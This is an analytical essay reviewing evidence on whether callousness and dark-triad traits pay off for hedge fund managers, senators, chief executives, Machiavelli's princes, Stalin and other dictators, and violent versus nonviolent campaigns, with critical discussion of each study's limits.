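The meta-analysis of leadership relied on ratings, which partly reflect how much people like a leader. The psychologists Leanne ten Brinke and Dacher Keltner instead used hedge funds' returns and the number of colleagues who cosponsored a senator's bills. A fund's returns don't depend on anyone's opinion of its manager. Colleagues' opinions do affect cosponsorship, but it records what they did rather than what they told a researcher. Everyone studied already held a powerful job, so the results can't show whether callousness helped anyone get one.

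### Returns at 101 hedge funds

Hedge funds are lightly regulated investment funds, mainly for institutions and rich people. TeamCo Advisers, a San Francisco firm that invested its clients' money in them, wanted to know whether personality could help it choose managers. According to Whyte (2019), in *Sports Cars, Psychopaths, and Testosterone*, the firm particularly wanted to avoid frauds like Bernard Madoff and approached Keltner and ten Brinke. Together with Aimee Kish, TeamCo's research director, they published *Hedge Fund Managers With Psychopathic Tendencies Make for Worse Investors* in 2017.

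The researchers used filmed interviews in which 101 managers answered an advisory firm's questions about markets and risk. The managers were all men in top positions and managed a median of $4.6 billion. Ten Brinke coded every clip without knowing the managers' results beforehand, and other analysts' ratings agreed closely with hers. According to FA Magazine's *‘Psychopath’ Hedge Fund Managers Make Less Money Than Nice Guys*, a manager scored higher on psychopathy if he smiled at other people's misfortunes or stayed eerily calm about emotional matters. Young (2017), in *Contrary to stereotypes, study of hedge fund managers finds psychopaths make poor investors*, lists other signs: erratic emotional expression for psychopathy, a dominant jaw and posture for Machiavellianism, and flashy clothes and frequent use of "I" for narcissism.

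The researchers compared these scores with the returns of each manager's flagship fund from October 2005 to September 2015. Managers with more psychopathic traits earned lower returns. Narcissistic managers earned about the same as others but took more risk, and Machiavellianism made no difference. The lower returns were linked only to psychopathy, though some press reports attributed them to the dark triad as a whole.

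The average return was 7.27% a year, and a manager one standard deviation above average on psychopathy earned 0.88 percentage points less. The table shows what a $1 million investment would become at these returns. The last row uses the average return for all hedge funds in the same period, taken from HedgeNordic's *Biggest Jerks in Hedge Fund Industry Underperform Peers*.

| | Return per year | Value after ten years | Profit |
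|---|---|---|---|
| **Average manager in the study** | 7.27% | $2.02 million | $1.02 million |
| **One standard deviation higher on psychopathy** | 6.39% | $1.86 million | $0.86 million |
| **Two standard deviations higher** | 5.51% | $1.71 million | $0.71 million |
| **Average hedge fund** | 4.36% | $1.53 million | $0.53 million |

One standard deviation of psychopathy therefore reduces the investor's profit by about $160,000, or 16%, and two standard deviations reduce it by about 30%. Young gives nearly the same percentages (15% and 30%) but puts the first loss at $1,161,694, which can't be right because it is more than the average manager's profit. The most likely explanation is an extra digit, since $161,694 would fit the calculation.

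FA Magazine and HedgeNordic describe the 0.88 points as the shortfall of everyone in the top 16% on psychopathy. That doesn't match the description in the table, because on a bell curve those people would average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. Young's percentages fit the table's version. The figure for two standard deviations is largely an extrapolation, because only two or three managers in a sample of 101 would normally score that high.

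### How far to trust the hedge fund result

Ten Brinke had described hedge funds as an arena "where virtue may not be the best strategy", according to *Study shows virtues, not vices, lead to more effective political leadership* (2016), a press release from the University of California, Berkeley. The finding therefore did not simply confirm her expectations.

However, a few minutes of film is a crude measure of character. The interviewers also asked the managers about their funds' performance, so a manager's answers could have revealed how well he was doing, even to someone who hadn't seen his record. Because the interviews dated from roughly the same ten years as the returns, the returns could also have influenced the managers' behaviour. A manager whose fund has just lost a fifth of its value may seem erratic, or unnaturally calm, because he is under strain.

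The sample is also small. With 101 people, a correlation must reach about 0.20 to be statistically significant, and the 95% confidence interval around a correlation of that size runs from almost zero to 0.38. The ten years included the 2008 financial crisis, and Young points out that dark traits might be an advantage in calmer markets.

The managers were an unusually successful group, and even the most psychopathic of them probably did better than the average hedge fund. Managers whose funds had collapsed are probably missing, so if callous managers take more risks and fail more often, the study understates how badly they do. But it could also overstate this if the advisory firm filmed managers who had either excellent records or great charm. The charming ones would then tend to have worse records, as in the management training programmes that Babiak and colleagues studied.

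The study also doesn't show which part of psychopathy matters. Someone buying shares on an exchange seldom needs to lie to or betray the seller, so a lack of scruples brings little benefit. Erratic emotion suggests impulsivity more than callousness, and an impulsive manager might sell in a panic or hold on to a bad investment. Young suggests another possibility, that managers with psychopathic traits bully their teams and so discourage good ideas. Under either explanation, a patient, callous manager could do as well as anyone else.

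### The manager's goal and the investor's

Investors want high returns, but a manager may care more about his own income. Suppose a firm charges 2% of the money it manages each year and 20% of the profit. With $4.6 billion and a return of 7.27%, it would collect about $159 million in a year. With a return of 6.39%, it would collect about $151 million, only 5% less. A manager charming enough to attract 5% more money could therefore make up the lost fees, although his investors would earn 16% less profit over ten years.

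*Fund manager narcissism* (Bauer, Scheld and Stolper, 2020) gives some evidence that fund managers can do this. The study covered 424 managers of mutual funds, which are open to ordinary savers. It measured narcissism by how often they said "I" or "my" in interviews instead of "we" or "our". On average, 37% of these words were singular.

The table shows the differences associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in narcissism.

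| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| **Returns** | None detectable |
| **Variability of returns** | 7% higher |
| **Odds of departing from the advertised investment style** | 41% higher |
| **Management fee, as a share of assets** | None detectable |
| **Money under management** | 10% higher, about $55 million |

Narcissistic managers gave savers more risk for the same return, yet ran larger funds. Since the fee rate was about the same, a larger fund would normally bring in more fees. The results for savers were worse in a later version of the research, in which narcissistic managers did about 1% a year worse than others after adjustment for risk, according to Panmure Liberum's *A narcissist manages money*.

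It is less clear how these managers came to run larger funds. Bauer and colleagues found that investors neither added nor withdrew money in response to narcissism, so narcissists may seek out large funds or be good at getting hired by them. Narcissism is also a poor proxy for callousness, since a vain manager may care about his clients and a ruthless one may have learned to say "we" to avoid sounding vain.

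### Senators before and after they led committees

For *Virtues, Vices, and Political Influence in the U.S. Senate* (2015), ten Brinke, Keltner and two colleagues rated all 151 people who served in the US Senate between January 1989 and December 1998. Their assistants watched the first minute of 502 speeches on the Senate floor, one for each senator in each two-year Congress. The researchers chose the opening minute because senators usually begin the same way, with a formal request to enter their words in the record and a short description of the bill or issue.

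The coders looked for signs of several virtues and vices. The Berkeley release gives these examples.

| Trait | Signs in the recording |
|---|---|
| **Courage** | A loud voice without stammers, eyes narrowed in determination |
| **Humanity** | A sympathetic tone or facial expression |
| **Temperance** | A slight smile, modest dress, eyes directed downward |
| **Psychopathy** | A lack of emotional expression, or a smile at other people's pain or failure |
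| **Narcissism** | First-person pronouns |
| **Machiavellianism** | An expansive posture, no sign of embarrassment or similar emotions |

The researchers measured each senator's influence by counting how many colleagues cosponsored the senator's bills, or formally added their names in support. They excluded symbolic bills that a large share of the Senate had signed. Scientific American's *Which Leads to Greater Political Power* reports that senators who attracted more cosponsors also got many more of their bills passed into law.

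Before senators took on a leadership role, neither virtues nor vices were related to how many cosponsors they attracted. Once they chaired a committee, the most virtuous senators gained about one extra cosponsor per bill, according to Pacific Standard's *Virtue, Vice, and the U.S. Senate*. Senators who showed signs of vice gained none, and those who showed signs of psychopathy may have lost support.

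The design usefully compares the same senators before and after promotion, so lasting advantages, such as representing a large state or having a gift for drafting popular bills, can't easily explain the change. Chairs also go mostly to senior members of the majority party, so a senator's promotion depends less on charm than a manager's does, and more on elections in other states.

But only senators who took on a leadership role during the decade can show such a change, and the Senate has only about 20 committees, so the main result must be based on far fewer than 151 people. The data also leave out callous candidates who lost their campaigns.

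The measure of character is the weakest part of the study. The recordings total about eight and a half hours, or just over three minutes per senator, and show them reading formal statements to colleagues and a television audience. Research on short clips suggests that viewers can judge some traits from as little as 30 seconds of video. But a skilled hypocrite would try hard to look sympathetic in this setting, and a decent senator with a flat voice could look cold.

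Some of the signs of virtue are also signs of skill. A loud voice without stammers may show courage, but it may equally show confidence and practice. A fearless and callous senator could therefore have scored well on courage, and the result may partly mean that confident speakers are more effective committee chairs. Ratings by people who know the senators would be a useful check, and *Personality on the Hill* describes a method of collecting such ratings from experts.

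### What senators may want instead

A ruthless senator may not care about cosponsors, since some politicians mainly want to be re-elected, get rich or appear on television. The Berkeley researchers also warned that their results came from one period and that Machiavellian methods might work better in another.

More recent evidence covers several of these goals, although it concerns insults rather than callousness. For *Entrepreneurs of conflict*, Jacob, Lelkes and Westwood (2026) collected 2.2 million public statements by members of both houses of the 2023–2025 Congress. They used a language model to identify personal attacks, and it was 97% accurate when checked against human coders. They counted attacks on someone's character but not criticism of their policies. About 71% of members made such attacks in fewer than 1% of their statements, if at all.

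The members who insulted people most got far more attention. The 25 most aggressive received more cable news coverage than the 75 least aggressive combined. On the social network X, posts containing a personal attack were shared 606 times on average, compared with 244 for posts that criticised policy.

Aggressive members of Congress gained little besides fame that Jacob and colleagues could measure. They raised no more money than other members, their wealth grew no faster, and they introduced no more bills. They won by larger margins, but only because more of them came from safe districts. In the House of Representatives, they also got fewer seats on prestigious committees. Insults therefore seem to be an efficient way to become famous but a poor way to gain power in Congress. Fame may still benefit members after they leave office, for example through a media contract, but the study did not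 cover this.

A careful, ruthless politician would not insult people in public if it brought no benefit. Such a person might be polite in public and dishonest in private, and counting insults would not reveal the dishonesty.

Senators sometimes learn things that other investors don't know, so scruples could easily lower the returns on their own investments. Kalli (2025), in *Your network is your net worth*, inferred senators' personalities from their speeches and examined their share trades between 2012 and 2020. Over long holding periods, conscientious senators' trades did worse than the market and extraverted senators' trades did better. Kalli attributes this to conscientious senators refusing to exploit privileged information and extraverts hearing more of it.

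A moral constraint may have cost the conscientious senators money, as the weak form of the claim predicts. But conscientious people also tend to be risk-averse, which could lower their returns even if moral constraints played no part. The study has no data on what any senator knew when trading.

### Chief executives and company results

Evidence about company bosses is more favourable to ruthlessness, at least in bargaining. *Bargaining your way to success* (Recendes, Aime and colleagues, 2022) reports that firms with more Machiavellian chief executives had lower production costs, borrowed more cheaply and paid smaller premiums for acquisitions. The researchers used videos to rate the Machiavellianism of 198 chief executives of large American firms. *The Impact of Machiavellian Leadership* reports a net saving of 6.6% of costs.

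If a company with revenue of $100 million and costs of $90 million cut all its costs by 6.6%, its profit would rise from $10 million to about $16 million. That would be a remarkable effect for one person's character, so the percentage probably applies only to the kinds of cost in the study. Firms that need to cut costs may also choose hard bargainers as CEOs. In *Are Machiavellian CEOs Good for Business?*, Bahr reports the researchers' caution that the savings may not outweigh the risks of the trait.

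The same skill could serve the executive at the company's expense. Recendes, Hill and colleagues argue in *Chief Executive Officer (CEO) Machiavellianism and Executive Pay* that Machiavellian chief executives are likely to be keener to negotiate their own pay and better at it, and so to obtain higher salaries and severance. Such an executive could be very rich when he left a mediocre company, having achieved his own goal even if the shareholders had not achieved theirs.

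Studies of overall company performance show no such clear advantage. Big Think describes a 2019 analysis by three British researchers that linked psychopathic characteristics in senior management to lower shareholder returns and slower revenue growth. However, their indicators of psychopathy included auditing problems and reduced charitable giving, which may be symptoms of a company in trouble rather than callous directors. According to Smith School of Business' *When Narcissism is a CEOs Kryponite*, some studies of narcissistic chief executives find higher profits relative to assets, while others find more expensive debt and worse financial reporting.

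Any effect of a chief executive's personality on the firm is probably modest. *Is the dark triad always detrimental to firm performance?* cites a meta-analysis that found generally small effects. One of the stronger links was a correlation of 0.18 between a chief executive's grandiose self-view and the firm's risk-taking, which accounts for about 3% of the variation in risk-taking.

Famous corporate criminals are not necessarily psychopaths either. Günter Stahl and two colleagues used the PCL-R to assess six chief executives involved in some of the largest frauds in history. WU Vienna's *Psychopaths in the C-Suite* reports that all six scored above the population average but below the threshold for psychopathy. One would expect such scores from ruthless people with enough self-control to reach the top of a company. But the researchers chose these six because their frauds had become notorious,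 so the cases can't show how often such executives get away with fraud.

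## Rulers and rebels who used cruelty

If ruthlessness is an advantage anywhere, it should be one for rulers who control their own courts and police, as many do. They can rob or kill people with much less risk of punishment than a chief executive, who would have to fear courts, regulators and the board.

### Agathocles and Cesare Borgia

The best-known defence of cruelty in politics is *The Prince*, which Niccolò Machiavelli, a former Florentine diplomat, wrote in 1513. One of his examples is Agathocles, a potter's son who rose through the army of Syracuse, in Sicily, to become its commander. In 317 BC Agathocles called the senate and people together as if to discuss public business, and at his signal his soldiers killed all the senators and the richest citizens. The Carthaginians later defeated him twice and besieged the city. He left part of his army to defend it, attacked Africa with the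 rest and forced the Carthaginians to make peace. He held power until he died in 289 BC, aged about 72.

Cesare Borgia began with more help but lost everything. His father, Pope Alexander VI, and the king of France helped him conquer the Romagna, a region of Italy that weak lords had left full of robbers. Borgia appointed a harsh governor, Ramiro d'Orco, who restored order. Borgia then had him killed and left the body in the square at Cesena beside a bloody knife, so that people would blame d'Orco for the harshness. When several commanders plotted against Borgia, he lured them to Senigallia with gifts and a false reconciliation and captured them on the last day of 1502.

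Alexander died in August 1503, when Borgia was dangerously ill. Machiavelli thought that Borgia could still have prevented the election of any pope he opposed. But Borgia accepted Julius II, whom he had injured, in return for promises that Julius did not keep. Borgia soon lost the Romagna and died in a skirmish in Spain in 1507, aged 31. Machiavelli blamed his fall mainly on bad luck but thought that accepting Julius was a mistake, because powerful people do not forget old injuries when they receive new favours.

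Agathocles and Borgia were both cruel and deceitful, so cruelty cannot explain why Agathocles kept power and Borgia lost it. Agathocles had spent years winning the loyalty of his own soldiers, while Borgia depended on his father and on foreign troops. Machiavelli also describes Oliverotto da Fermo, who invited the uncle who had raised him to a banquet, had him and the town's leading citizens murdered, and made himself ruler of Fermo. He ruled for a year before he and other commanders believed Borgia's promises and went to Senigallia, where Borgia's men strangled him.

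Even Agathocles did not get everything a ruler might want. Machiavelli admired his courage but refused to count him among the best of men, because "such methods may gain empire, but not glory". The lack of glory doesn't matter to a ruler who wants only power, but many also want admiration.

### Cruelty used well and badly

Machiavelli argues that Agathocles lived safely among his own citizens, while many other cruel rulers fell, because he used cruelty well. By this he means that a ruler commits all the cruel acts his security requires at once, then stops and starts to benefit his subjects. A ruler who begins with a few cruel acts and adds more over time uses cruelty badly. He is "always compelled to keep the knife in his hand", because his subjects never feel safe enough to support him.

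The distinction is hard to use as advice. Rulers who keep discovering plots cannot safely stop killing, so short bursts of cruelty may go with long reigns because the rulers who stopped were already secure, rather than because stopping made them secure. A usurper also cannot know beforehand whether the first massacre will be enough.

Machiavelli's other limit on cruelty is that a ruler must avoid hatred. In *The Prince* he argues that a ruler who cannot be both loved and feared should choose to be feared, because people forget their obligations more easily than the threat of punishment. But the ruler must leave his subjects' property and women alone. Machiavelli thought men forgive the killing of a father sooner than the loss of an inheritance.

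His reason is that plotters need accomplices, and anyone they approach can earn a reward by denouncing them. If the public likes the ruler, plotters must also expect revenge afterwards. When the Canneschi family murdered the ruler of Bologna, Annibale Bentivoglio, the people rose and killed them. Having heard that a supposed blacksmith's son in Florence was a Bentivoglio, the people sent for him and gave him the government.

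*The Prince* also contains a small test of whether cruel rulers last longer. Machiavelli reviews the ten Roman emperors from Marcus Aurelius to Maximinus. He dismisses three as contemptible and describes the other seven as either humane or cruel. The table adds the approximate length of each reign, excluding years as a junior partner to another emperor.

| Emperor | Character | Reign | End |
|---|---|---|---|
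| **Marcus Aurelius** | Humane | 19 years | Died in power |
| **Pertinax** | Humane | 3 months | Soldiers killed him |
| **Alexander Severus** | Humane | 13 years | Soldiers killed him |
| **Commodus** | Cruel | 13 years | Conspirators killed him |
| **Septimius Severus** | Cruel | 18 years | Died in power |
| **Caracalla** | Cruel | 6 years | An officer killed him |
| **Maximinus** | Cruel | 3 years | Soldiers killed him |

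The humane emperors reigned for an average of about 11 years and the cruel ones for about 10, and one of each kind died naturally in power. Seven cases are too few to establish a rule, but these give no sign that cruelty helped. Machiavelli attributes the results to other factors. Marcus had inherited the throne and owed it to nobody, while Severus kept the army on his side and was good at deceiving rivals. Pertinax fell because he tried to make corrupt soldiers live honestly, and Machiavelli remarks that good works can earn a ruler as much hatred as bad ones.

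Caracalla's death shows how cruelty differs from ruthlessness. He had killed a centurion's brother and threatened the centurion every day, yet kept him in his bodyguard. The centurion murdered Caracalla. A calculating ruler with no scruples would not have taken that risk for the pleasure of insulting a subordinate.

Machiavelli is also selective about what counts as success. He credits Hannibal's cruelty with keeping an army of many nations from ever mutinying, and he blames a mutiny in Spain on the leniency of the Roman general Scipio. But an obedient army was only a means to winning the war, which Carthage lost after Scipio defeated Hannibal at Zama in 202 BC.

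### Stalin's rise to power

Archives let us follow Joseph Stalin's career in far more detail than that of Agathocles. In April 1922 the Communist Party made him General Secretary. *Appointment of Stalin as General Secretary*, from Seventeen Moments in Soviet History, describes this as a managerial job, created to run the party's staff and enforce its decisions, for which a tough and efficient organiser seemed a natural choice. In a letter dictated in January 1923, Lenin urged the party to find a way to remove Stalin from the post.

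Lenin died a year later. The party leaders Grigory Zinoviev and Lev Kamenev defended Stalin when the Central Committee considered the letter, because they wanted his help against Leon Trotsky. Stalin then changed allies each time he defeated an opponent.

| Period | Stalin's main allies | Main opponents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1923–1925** | Zinoviev and Kamenev | Trotsky | Trotsky lost control of the army |
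| **1925–1927** | Nikolai Bukharin | Zinoviev and Kamenev, later joined by Trotsky | The party expelled all three |
| **1928–1929** | Vyacheslav Molotov and other loyal colleagues | Bukharin | Bukharin lost his seat on the Politburo |

Stalin's opponents also damaged one another. In late 1924 Trotsky reminded the party that Zinoviev and Kamenev had opposed the seizure of power in October 1917. *Lenin's Succession*, from Seventeen Moments in Soviet History, adds that Stalin's slogan of "socialism in one country" made Trotsky seem to lack faith in the Soviet Union.

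The usual explanation of Stalin's victory is that he controlled appointments. Harris (2009), in *Stalin as General Secretary*, calls this the "circular flow of power". In this account, Stalin appointed local party secretaries and protected their jobs, they voted for him at party congresses, and he used their votes to remove his rivals.

The archives support only part of this account. Davies and Harris, in *Joseph Stalin*, report that Stalin's office could barely keep up with assigning officials, and that there is little evidence he built a personal following through it. The office was more useful for finding out what officials wanted. Many disliked open debate within the party, and Stalin used this to harass his rivals and keep their ideas from spreading. Many officials voted for him because they thought he served their interests. They became less sure when he imposed impossible production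 targets, but by then they had helped destroy the procedures that would have let them object.

A scrupulous politician could also have learned what officials wanted and promised it to them. Stalin's lack of scruples probably mattered more when he turned on people who had helped him. He had Zinoviev and Kamenev shot in 1936 and Bukharin in 1938, and an agent of his secret police murdered Trotsky in Mexico in 1940. According to figures Nikita Khrushchev gave the party in 1956, the police arrested and shot 98 of the 139 people elected to the Central Committee in 1934.

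These killings came after Stalin had won, so they can't explain how he won. In the 1920s he defeated his party rivals with votes, dismissals, expulsions and exile. He used far more violence against the peasants, whose grain and land the state seized, but most of that also came after the succession struggle.

Stalin's rivals were ruthless too, at least towards people outside the party. As head of the army in the civil war, Trotsky ordered officials to hold officers' families hostage, and in 1920 he wrote a book defending terror. Zinoviev said in 1918 that about a tenth of Soviet Russia's 100 million people could not be won over and would have to be annihilated. Bukharin, later a moderate, wrote in 1920 that the state could use compulsion, including executions, to create communist citizens.

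The Bolsheviks had taken power by force and kept it by terror, so ruthlessness may explain why no one more scrupulous was in the contest that Stalin won. Ruthlessness that all the contenders shared can't explain why he beat the others. He may have been more ruthless than they were, but he also held a better office, built alliances patiently and offered provincial officials what they wanted. Trotsky, by contrast, was notoriously arrogant towards colleagues.

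Stalin succeeded in keeping power until he died in 1953, at the age of 74, but he could not get everything he wanted. Davies and Harris describe a leader who never felt secure and was constantly frustrated by ministries and regional officials who kept bargaining for easier targets. In the later 1930s, many people around him became afraid to act on their own and tried to guess his wishes instead.

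### The purge of the Red Army

In June 1937 a secret court condemned Marshal Mikhail Tukhachevsky and seven other senior commanders for treason, and executioners shot them immediately. Within two years, three of the army's five marshals were dead. The authorities dismissed about 34,000 officers in 1937 and 1938 and had reinstated about 11,500 of them, roughly one in three, by 1940.

The purge may have helped Stalin stay in power, but it interfered with another of his aims, which was for the Soviet Union to survive a war he thought inevitable. The Red Army attacked Finland in November 1939 and lost about 127,000 men dead or missing, compared with about 26,000 on the Finnish side. The German army invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941 and had taken more than three million Soviet prisoners by the end of the year.

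Fear also affected what Stalin's subordinates told him. Filipp Golikov, the head of military intelligence, passed on many reports that Germany was about to attack but labelled the most alarming ones doubtful or deliberate disinformation, as Stalin believed they were. Several of Golikov's predecessors had died in the purges, so he had good reason not to contradict Stalin.

Historians disagree about how much of this disaster the purge caused. Robert Conquest (1968), in *The Great Terror*, held that the purge had crippled the army's leadership. Roger Reese (1996), in *Stalin's Reluctant Soldiers*, argued that earlier writers had exaggerated the share of officers who disappeared because they underestimated the size of the officer corps. The army more than tripled in size between 1937 and 1941, so it would have been short of trained officers even without the purge. But an average over all officers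 understates the loss at the top. A general experienced in planning large operations takes many years to replace, while an army can train a new lieutenant in months.

Historians also disagree about Stalin's motives. The older view is that he invented a plot as a pretext for destroying the army, the only institution that could have overthrown him. In *The Red Army and the Great Terror* (2015), Peter Whitewood argues that Stalin sincerely but wrongly believed that foreign agents had infiltrated the army. Davies and Harris similarly describe the terror as a response to insecurity and largely imaginary enemies.

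If Whitewood is right, the purge is an example of a ruthless agent misjudging a risk. Interrogators tortured prisoners for confessions, the prisoners named other people to stop the pain, and the police treated these names as proof of a larger conspiracy. A rule against torturing suspects or shooting them without real evidence would have protected the officers and also saved Stalin from his own mistake.

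The purge could still have made Stalin safer. Molotov maintained in old age that it had removed people who might have sided with the enemy. Nobody in the army or the Politburo tried to overthrow Stalin in 1941, although his misjudgement had brought the state close to collapse. Anastas Mikoyan, a Politburo member, recalled that when he and his colleagues went to see Stalin that June, Stalin seemed to expect them to arrest him. They instead asked him to lead a new war cabinet. Terror may have left no one willing to move against him, but his colleagues may also have thought that changing leaders during an invasion was more dangerous than keeping him.

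### How dictators lose power

Stalin's fear of his colleagues was reasonable given his position. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, Milan Svolik (2012) distinguishes between two threats to dictators, the people they rule and the elites they rule with. He recorded how 303 dictators lost power between 1946 and 2008, leaving out those who died naturally or left office constitutionally.

| How they lost power | Number | Share |
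|---|---|---|
| **Coup by insiders** | 205 | 68% |
| **Popular uprising** | 32 | 11% |
| **Public pressure for democracy** | 30 | 10% |
| **Assassination** | 20 | 7% |
| **Foreign intervention** | 16 | 5% |

Insiders removed more than three times as many of these dictators as uprisings and public pressure combined. A dictator therefore has more to fear from betraying a general than from mistreating a village. But public hatred can still endanger him, because generals may stage a coup when they expect the public to welcome it, as Machiavelli warned.

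Svolik uses game theory to explain why some dictators escape this threat. A new dictator shares power with allies, who can overthrow him if he takes too much. But they may be killed if a coup fails, and they can't always tell whether a dismissal or a new security unit is a power grab. A dictator can exploit this doubt by taking power in small steps. Most who try this risk a coup, but if the allies wait too long, the dictator becomes too strong for them to remove. Stalin's path from colleague to unchallenged ruler fits this description.

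A purge is a larger step of the same kind, and a simple calculation shows when it could be worthwhile. Suppose a dictator has a 10% chance of being overthrown each year. A purge would cut this to 5%, but it carries a 20% chance that the intended victims will strike first. The table shows the dictator's chance of still being in power.

| | After 3 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| **No purge** | 73% | 35% |
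| **Purge** | 69% | 48% |

With these numbers, the purge improves the dictator's prospects only if he plans to rule for more than about four years. If he waits until his rivals are disorganised, which lowers the chance that they strike first to 5%, the purge improves his prospects within a year.

Dictators seem to wait for such moments. Jun Koga Sudduth (2017), in *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships*, found that they tend to purge the military when officers are temporarily least able to resist, such as soon after a successful coup. Malcolm Easton and Randolph Siverson (2018), in *Leader survival and purges after a failed coup d'état*, found that among leaders who survived a coup attempt, those who then purged opponents stayed in office longer.

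This is some of the best evidence that ruthlessness helps rulers keep power, but it probably overstates the benefit. If dictators purge mainly when their rivals are weak, those who purged were already safer than those who did not. A purge can also replace one danger with another. In *The Enemy Within*, Philip Roessler (2011) found that African rulers who excluded rival ethnic groups from government faced fewer coups but more civil wars.

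Stalin's successors chose a different way to protect themselves. They shot Lavrenty Beria, the former head of the secret police, in 1953, but after that they stopped killing colleagues who lost power struggles. When Molotov and others tried and failed to remove Khrushchev in 1957, Khrushchev sent Molotov to Mongolia as ambassador. When Khrushchev's colleagues removed him in 1964, they gave him a pension. All of these men had been willing to use violence under Stalin. A rule against killing losers made it harder for any of them to become a second Stalin, but it let them all survive a political defeat.

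### Why brutality pays rulers with few supporters

In *The Dictator's Handbook*, Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and Alastair Smith (2011) explain brutality by the number of people whose support a ruler needs. Every ruler has to keep a group of essential supporters content. These are the millions of voters who make up a winning majority in a democracy, but may be a few hundred generals, officials and businessmen in a dictatorship.

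Suppose a ruler of 10 million people has $1 billion to spend. He can divide it among his essential supporters, or he can build roads and clinics worth $300 to every person in the country. If he has 5 million essential supporters, each would get $200, so they prefer the roads and clinics. If he has 1,000, each would get $1 million, so they prefer the money, even though the roads and clinics would produce $3 billion of benefits in total.

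A ruler can pay even less if his supporters are easy to replace. Suppose he chose his 1,000 supporters from a pool of 100,000 party members. A supporter who backs a rival has a 1% chance of getting a place in the rival's inner circle. If the place is worth $1 million, that chance is worth $10,000, so the ruler can keep each supporter loyal by paying him slightly more than that. If the pool were only 2,000 people, the chance would be 50% and the ruler would have to pay each supporter more than $500,000.

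On this theory, a ruler takes little political risk by brutalising people outside his small group of supporters, because they can't remove him unless they rebel. He can tax them heavily, force them to work and pay soldiers well to shoot protesters. He can also threaten his supporters, who know that thousands of others want their jobs.

Bueno de Mesquita has compared King Leopold II's rule in Belgium with his rule in the Congo. In Belgium, Leopold needed the support of an elected parliament, and the country widened voting rights and limited child labour during his reign. In the Congo, which he ruled as his private possession from 1885 to 1908, his agents used killing, mutilation and hostage-taking to force people to collect rubber. Leopold ruled both countries, so his character alone can't explain the difference.

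The theory supports the weak claim that ruthlessness helps in some settings, but it supports brutality less than it first appears to. If the ruler with 1,000 supporters pays each of them $20,000, he spends $20 million and has $980 million left. He can keep that money or spend all of it on roads and clinics without losing any essential supporter. A scrupulous ruler in this position has to be willing to pay off generals, but he does not have to terrorise the public.

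### Violent and nonviolent campaigns

According to the Harvard Gazette's *Why nonviolent resistance beats violent force in effecting social political change* (2019), the political scientist Erica Chenoweth at first suspected that only violence had achieved major political change. Chenoweth had studied the Russian, French, Algerian and American revolutions, which were all violent and successful.

Chenoweth and Maria Stephan then collected data on 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006. In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (Stephan and Chenoweth, 2008), they report that 53% of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones. About a third of the campaigns were nonviolent, so every 300 campaigns would include about 53 nonviolent successes and 52 violent ones. Someone who studied only successful campaigns would find about equal numbers of each and miss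 the difference in success rates.

Chenoweth and Stephan attribute the difference to participation and loyalty. Nonviolent campaigns attract more active supporters than armed ones, partly because members don't have to fight or hide in the mountains. Governments also find it harder to justify a violent crackdown on them, and soldiers and officials are more likely to change sides. Armed rebels give wavering soldiers a reason to stay loyal.

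One objection is that people take up arms where the government is most brutal and success is least likely. Stephan and Chenoweth address this by comparing campaigns that met with repression, and report that nonviolent ones were six times more likely to succeed. If violent campaigns under repression succeeded about 26% of the time, six times that rate would be more than 100%, so the figure probably refers to odds, which would raise a 26% chance to about 68%. The comparison only partly answers the objection, because governments also differ in how brutal their repression is.

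Both methods have become less successful. In *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*, Chenoweth (2020) reports that fewer than 34% of nonviolent campaigns since 2010 had succeeded, and only 8% of violent ones. Nonviolent campaigns used to succeed about twice as often as violent ones and now succeed about four times as often, although the gap in percentage points has narrowed. Nonviolent campaigns have also become smaller, with average peak participation falling from 2.7% of the population in the 1990s to 1.3% after 2010. Chenoweth thinks that governments have learned to respond more cleverly and that movements rely too much on street protests, which are easier to organise than strikes but put less pressure on a government.

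Critics have questioned how the researchers selected and classified the campaigns. Small nonviolent movements that a government crushes early may never grow large enough to count, which would make nonviolence look more successful than it is. Alexei Anisin (2020), in *Debunking the Myths Behind Nonviolent Civil Resistance*, added campaigns he thought the data had left out and separated strictly peaceful movements from those in which unarmed people rioted or fought the police. By his count, strictly peaceful movements no longer had a clear advantage over those that used unarmed violence. Mohammad Ali Kadivar and Neil Ketchley (2018), in *Sticks, Stones, and Molotov Cocktails*, likewise found that riots often accompanied transitions to democracy and were associated with political liberalisation.

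These recounts weaken the case for strict nonviolence more than they support armed rebellion. A crowd that throws stones is also far from ruthless. People can choose peaceful methods because they work, or take up arms because they care about others, so comparing campaigns by their methods gives evidence about whether killing works, but not about whether people without scruples do better.

A campaign's leader may also have different goals from its members. In their 2011 book, Chenoweth and Stephan estimated that a country had a 57% chance of being a democracy five years after a successful nonviolent campaign, and less than a 6% chance after a successful violent one. Combining these figures with the success rates gives a rough idea of what each kind of leader could expect.

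| | Campaign succeeds and the country is a democracy five years later | Campaign succeeds and it is not |
|---|---|---|
| **Nonviolent** | 30% | 23% |
| **Violent** | Less than 2% | 24% |

Nonviolence is far better for someone who wants democracy, but it has no advantage for someone who wants to become a dictator, because violent and nonviolent campaigns are about equally likely to end in a way that leaves room for a dictator. The would-be dictator may even prefer violence, because it leaves him in command of an army when the government falls. Violence can therefore suit a movement's leader even when it is inefficient for the movement.

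### Malevolent people among rulers

In *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, Althaus and Baumann (2020) argue that malevolent people often rise to power and may be overrepresented among political, military and business leaders. By malevolence they mean very high levels of the dark triad traits or of sadism, which is pleasure in other people's suffering. Their main examples are Hitler, Stalin and Mao, and they also list Saddam Hussein, Mussolini, Pol Pot and others. They focus mainly on the harm such people could do, especially with advanced technology, rather than on whether malevolence is efficient.

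Althaus and Baumann give several reasons to expect people with these traits to be overrepresented among rulers. Such people tend to be obsessed with power and fame, so more of them seek high office. Where the rule of law has broken down, people who are reluctant to murder or betray others are at a considerable disadvantage. Other people are also poor at recognising the danger. Churchill said that Neville Chamberlain had been wrong to trust Hitler but that he himself was not wrong about Stalin, and President Truman thought that Stalin would keep his agreements. Althaus and Baumann acknowledge that politicians may have said such things for political reasons.

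*How many politicians are psychopaths?* similarly argues that modest people who would make excellent leaders often don't seek power, and that among people who do seek it, the manipulative and power-obsessed are more likely to get it. But if malevolent people simply seek power more often, they will be overrepresented among rulers even if malevolence doesn't help them win it.

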